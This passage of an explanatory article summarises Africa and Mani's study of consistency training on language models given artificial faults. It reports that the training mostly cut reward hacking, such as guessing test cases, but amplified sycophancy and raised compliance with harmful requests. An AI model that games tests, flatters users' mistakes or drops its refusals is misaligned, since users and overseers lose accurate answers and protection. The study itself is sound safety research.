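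| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Consistency training mostly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it made sycophancy worse in three of four runs. It had no systematic effect on spurious correlation. The increase in sycophancy from matching answers was not statistically significant by itself, but the overall pattern for sycophancy was very unlikely to be due to chance.

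Africa and Mani think the difference lies in how varied each fault is. They compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for the same questions, and the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed one template of approval and praise, while the hacks took many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to raise a count. Training for consistency will tend to remove varied behaviour and keep behaviour that is uniform. Because the measurement compares two models, it is only indirect evidence about how stable one model's behaviour is.

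The faults were artificial, and models that acquire a fault in ordinary training may respond differently. Other language models scored many of the tests. The largest models had only one run each, and in those runs reward hacking became more common instead of less, so the benefits may not extend to larger systems.

### Does choosing among answers explain the results?

Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep the one with the highest score, which may be the model's confidence or another model's rating. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show the fault, this selection makes the fault more common, and choosing from more answers makes it more common still. Both effects reverse if higher-scoring answers are less likely to show the fault.

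Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 40 per cent of its answers. Half its answers get a high score, and 60 per cent of those agree with the mistake, compared with 20 per cent of the low-scoring half. If the developer generates three answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be a low-scoring answer only one time in eight, when all three are low. The share of answers that agree with the mistake therefore rises to 55 per cent, and with eight answers to choose from it comes close to 60. If instead 20 per cent of the high-scoring answers and 60 per cent of the low-scoring ones agreed with the mistake, choosing the best of three would reduce the share to 25 per cent. If both figures were 40 per cent, the share would stay at 40 per cent.

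A developer can therefore estimate the effect of selection before training by checking whether the fault is more common among high-scoring answers. Africa and Mani found little relation between score and fault in most cases. Among a large model's answers on reward hacking, for instance, the share with the fault stayed between 47 and 56 per cent from the lowest scores to the highest. Selection should then have had little effect, yet training changed the models' behaviour a great deal.

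Africa and Mani also varied the number of answers from one to sixteen. With only one answer, the score can't affect which answer the model trains on. Reward hacking still fell by 22 points with the self-scoring method and 17 points with the confidence-based method, at least about as much as with more answers. They conclude that the main cause is probably a general shift in what the model writes. The answers it generates for its own training differ as a whole from its earlier ones, and training on them moves it away from the narrow behaviour it had just learned.

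In a control, the model wrote its single most likely answer to each question and trained on those answers, with no scoring, comparison or revision. Reward hacking fell in 70 per cent of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80 per cent, though by only 0.8 points. Much of the apparent benefit of consistency training may therefore come from further training on the model's own answers.

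The results differed for sycophancy, which hardly changed in the control (−0.7 points) but rose by 4.2 points when the model kept its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised its drafts. Africa and Mani infer that choosing and revising answers amplifies sycophancy. That explanation is incomplete, because the two cue methods also amplified sycophancy without choosing or revising answers. Africa and Mani acknowledge that a full causal account is still missing.

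### What separates the successes from the failures

The effect of consistency training depends heavily on how the model behaves beforehand. Earlier studies by Chua and colleagues (2024) and Irpan and colleagues (2025) found that the two cue methods made models less likely to follow misleading cues. Africa and Mani attribute the difference between those results and their own to the models' starting points. An ordinary model gives a sound answer to a neutral question, and training carries that answer over to the version in which the user states an opinion. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic too.

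In the same study, consistency training on average raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama models that had only learned to predict text, but left it almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in versions that developers had trained with human feedback. That feedback had already supplied the correction, and consistency training preserved it.

The effect of training also depends on which conditions it compares. The dilemmas from novels contained no user with a stake in the answer, so nothing in the Google DeepMind training discouraged the model from siding with the user. To give verdicts that don't depend on the narrator, the model would have to be trained on pairs of accounts of the same story, one told by Tom and the other by Maria. Even then, it could meet the consistency requirement by always blaming whoever cancelled.

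Consistency training also needs some source of right answers, even if nobody writes them down. In the factual experiments, the documents supplied evidence and the penalty kept the model close to what it had learned before. Internal coherence maximization relies on the pretrained model's knowledge. The same approach could work for a moral question on which the training text is mostly right but the model's answers vary. If most of the text shares an error, more samples or paraphrases will not reveal it.

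A developer who trains a model for consistency also loses inconsistency as a warning sign. A model that used to contradict itself on a dispute may now give the wrong verdict every time, which lowers its flip rate. The developer therefore needs to count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, on cases held out of training. She also needs separate tests for behaviour that the training was not meant to affect.

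Africa and Mani ran one such test on requests for harmful help. Before consistency training, the faulty models' average compliance score was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards the average was 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. The pressure to be consistent may not be the cause, since further training of any kind can weaken a model's refusals. But a developer who measured only consistency would not have noticed the change.
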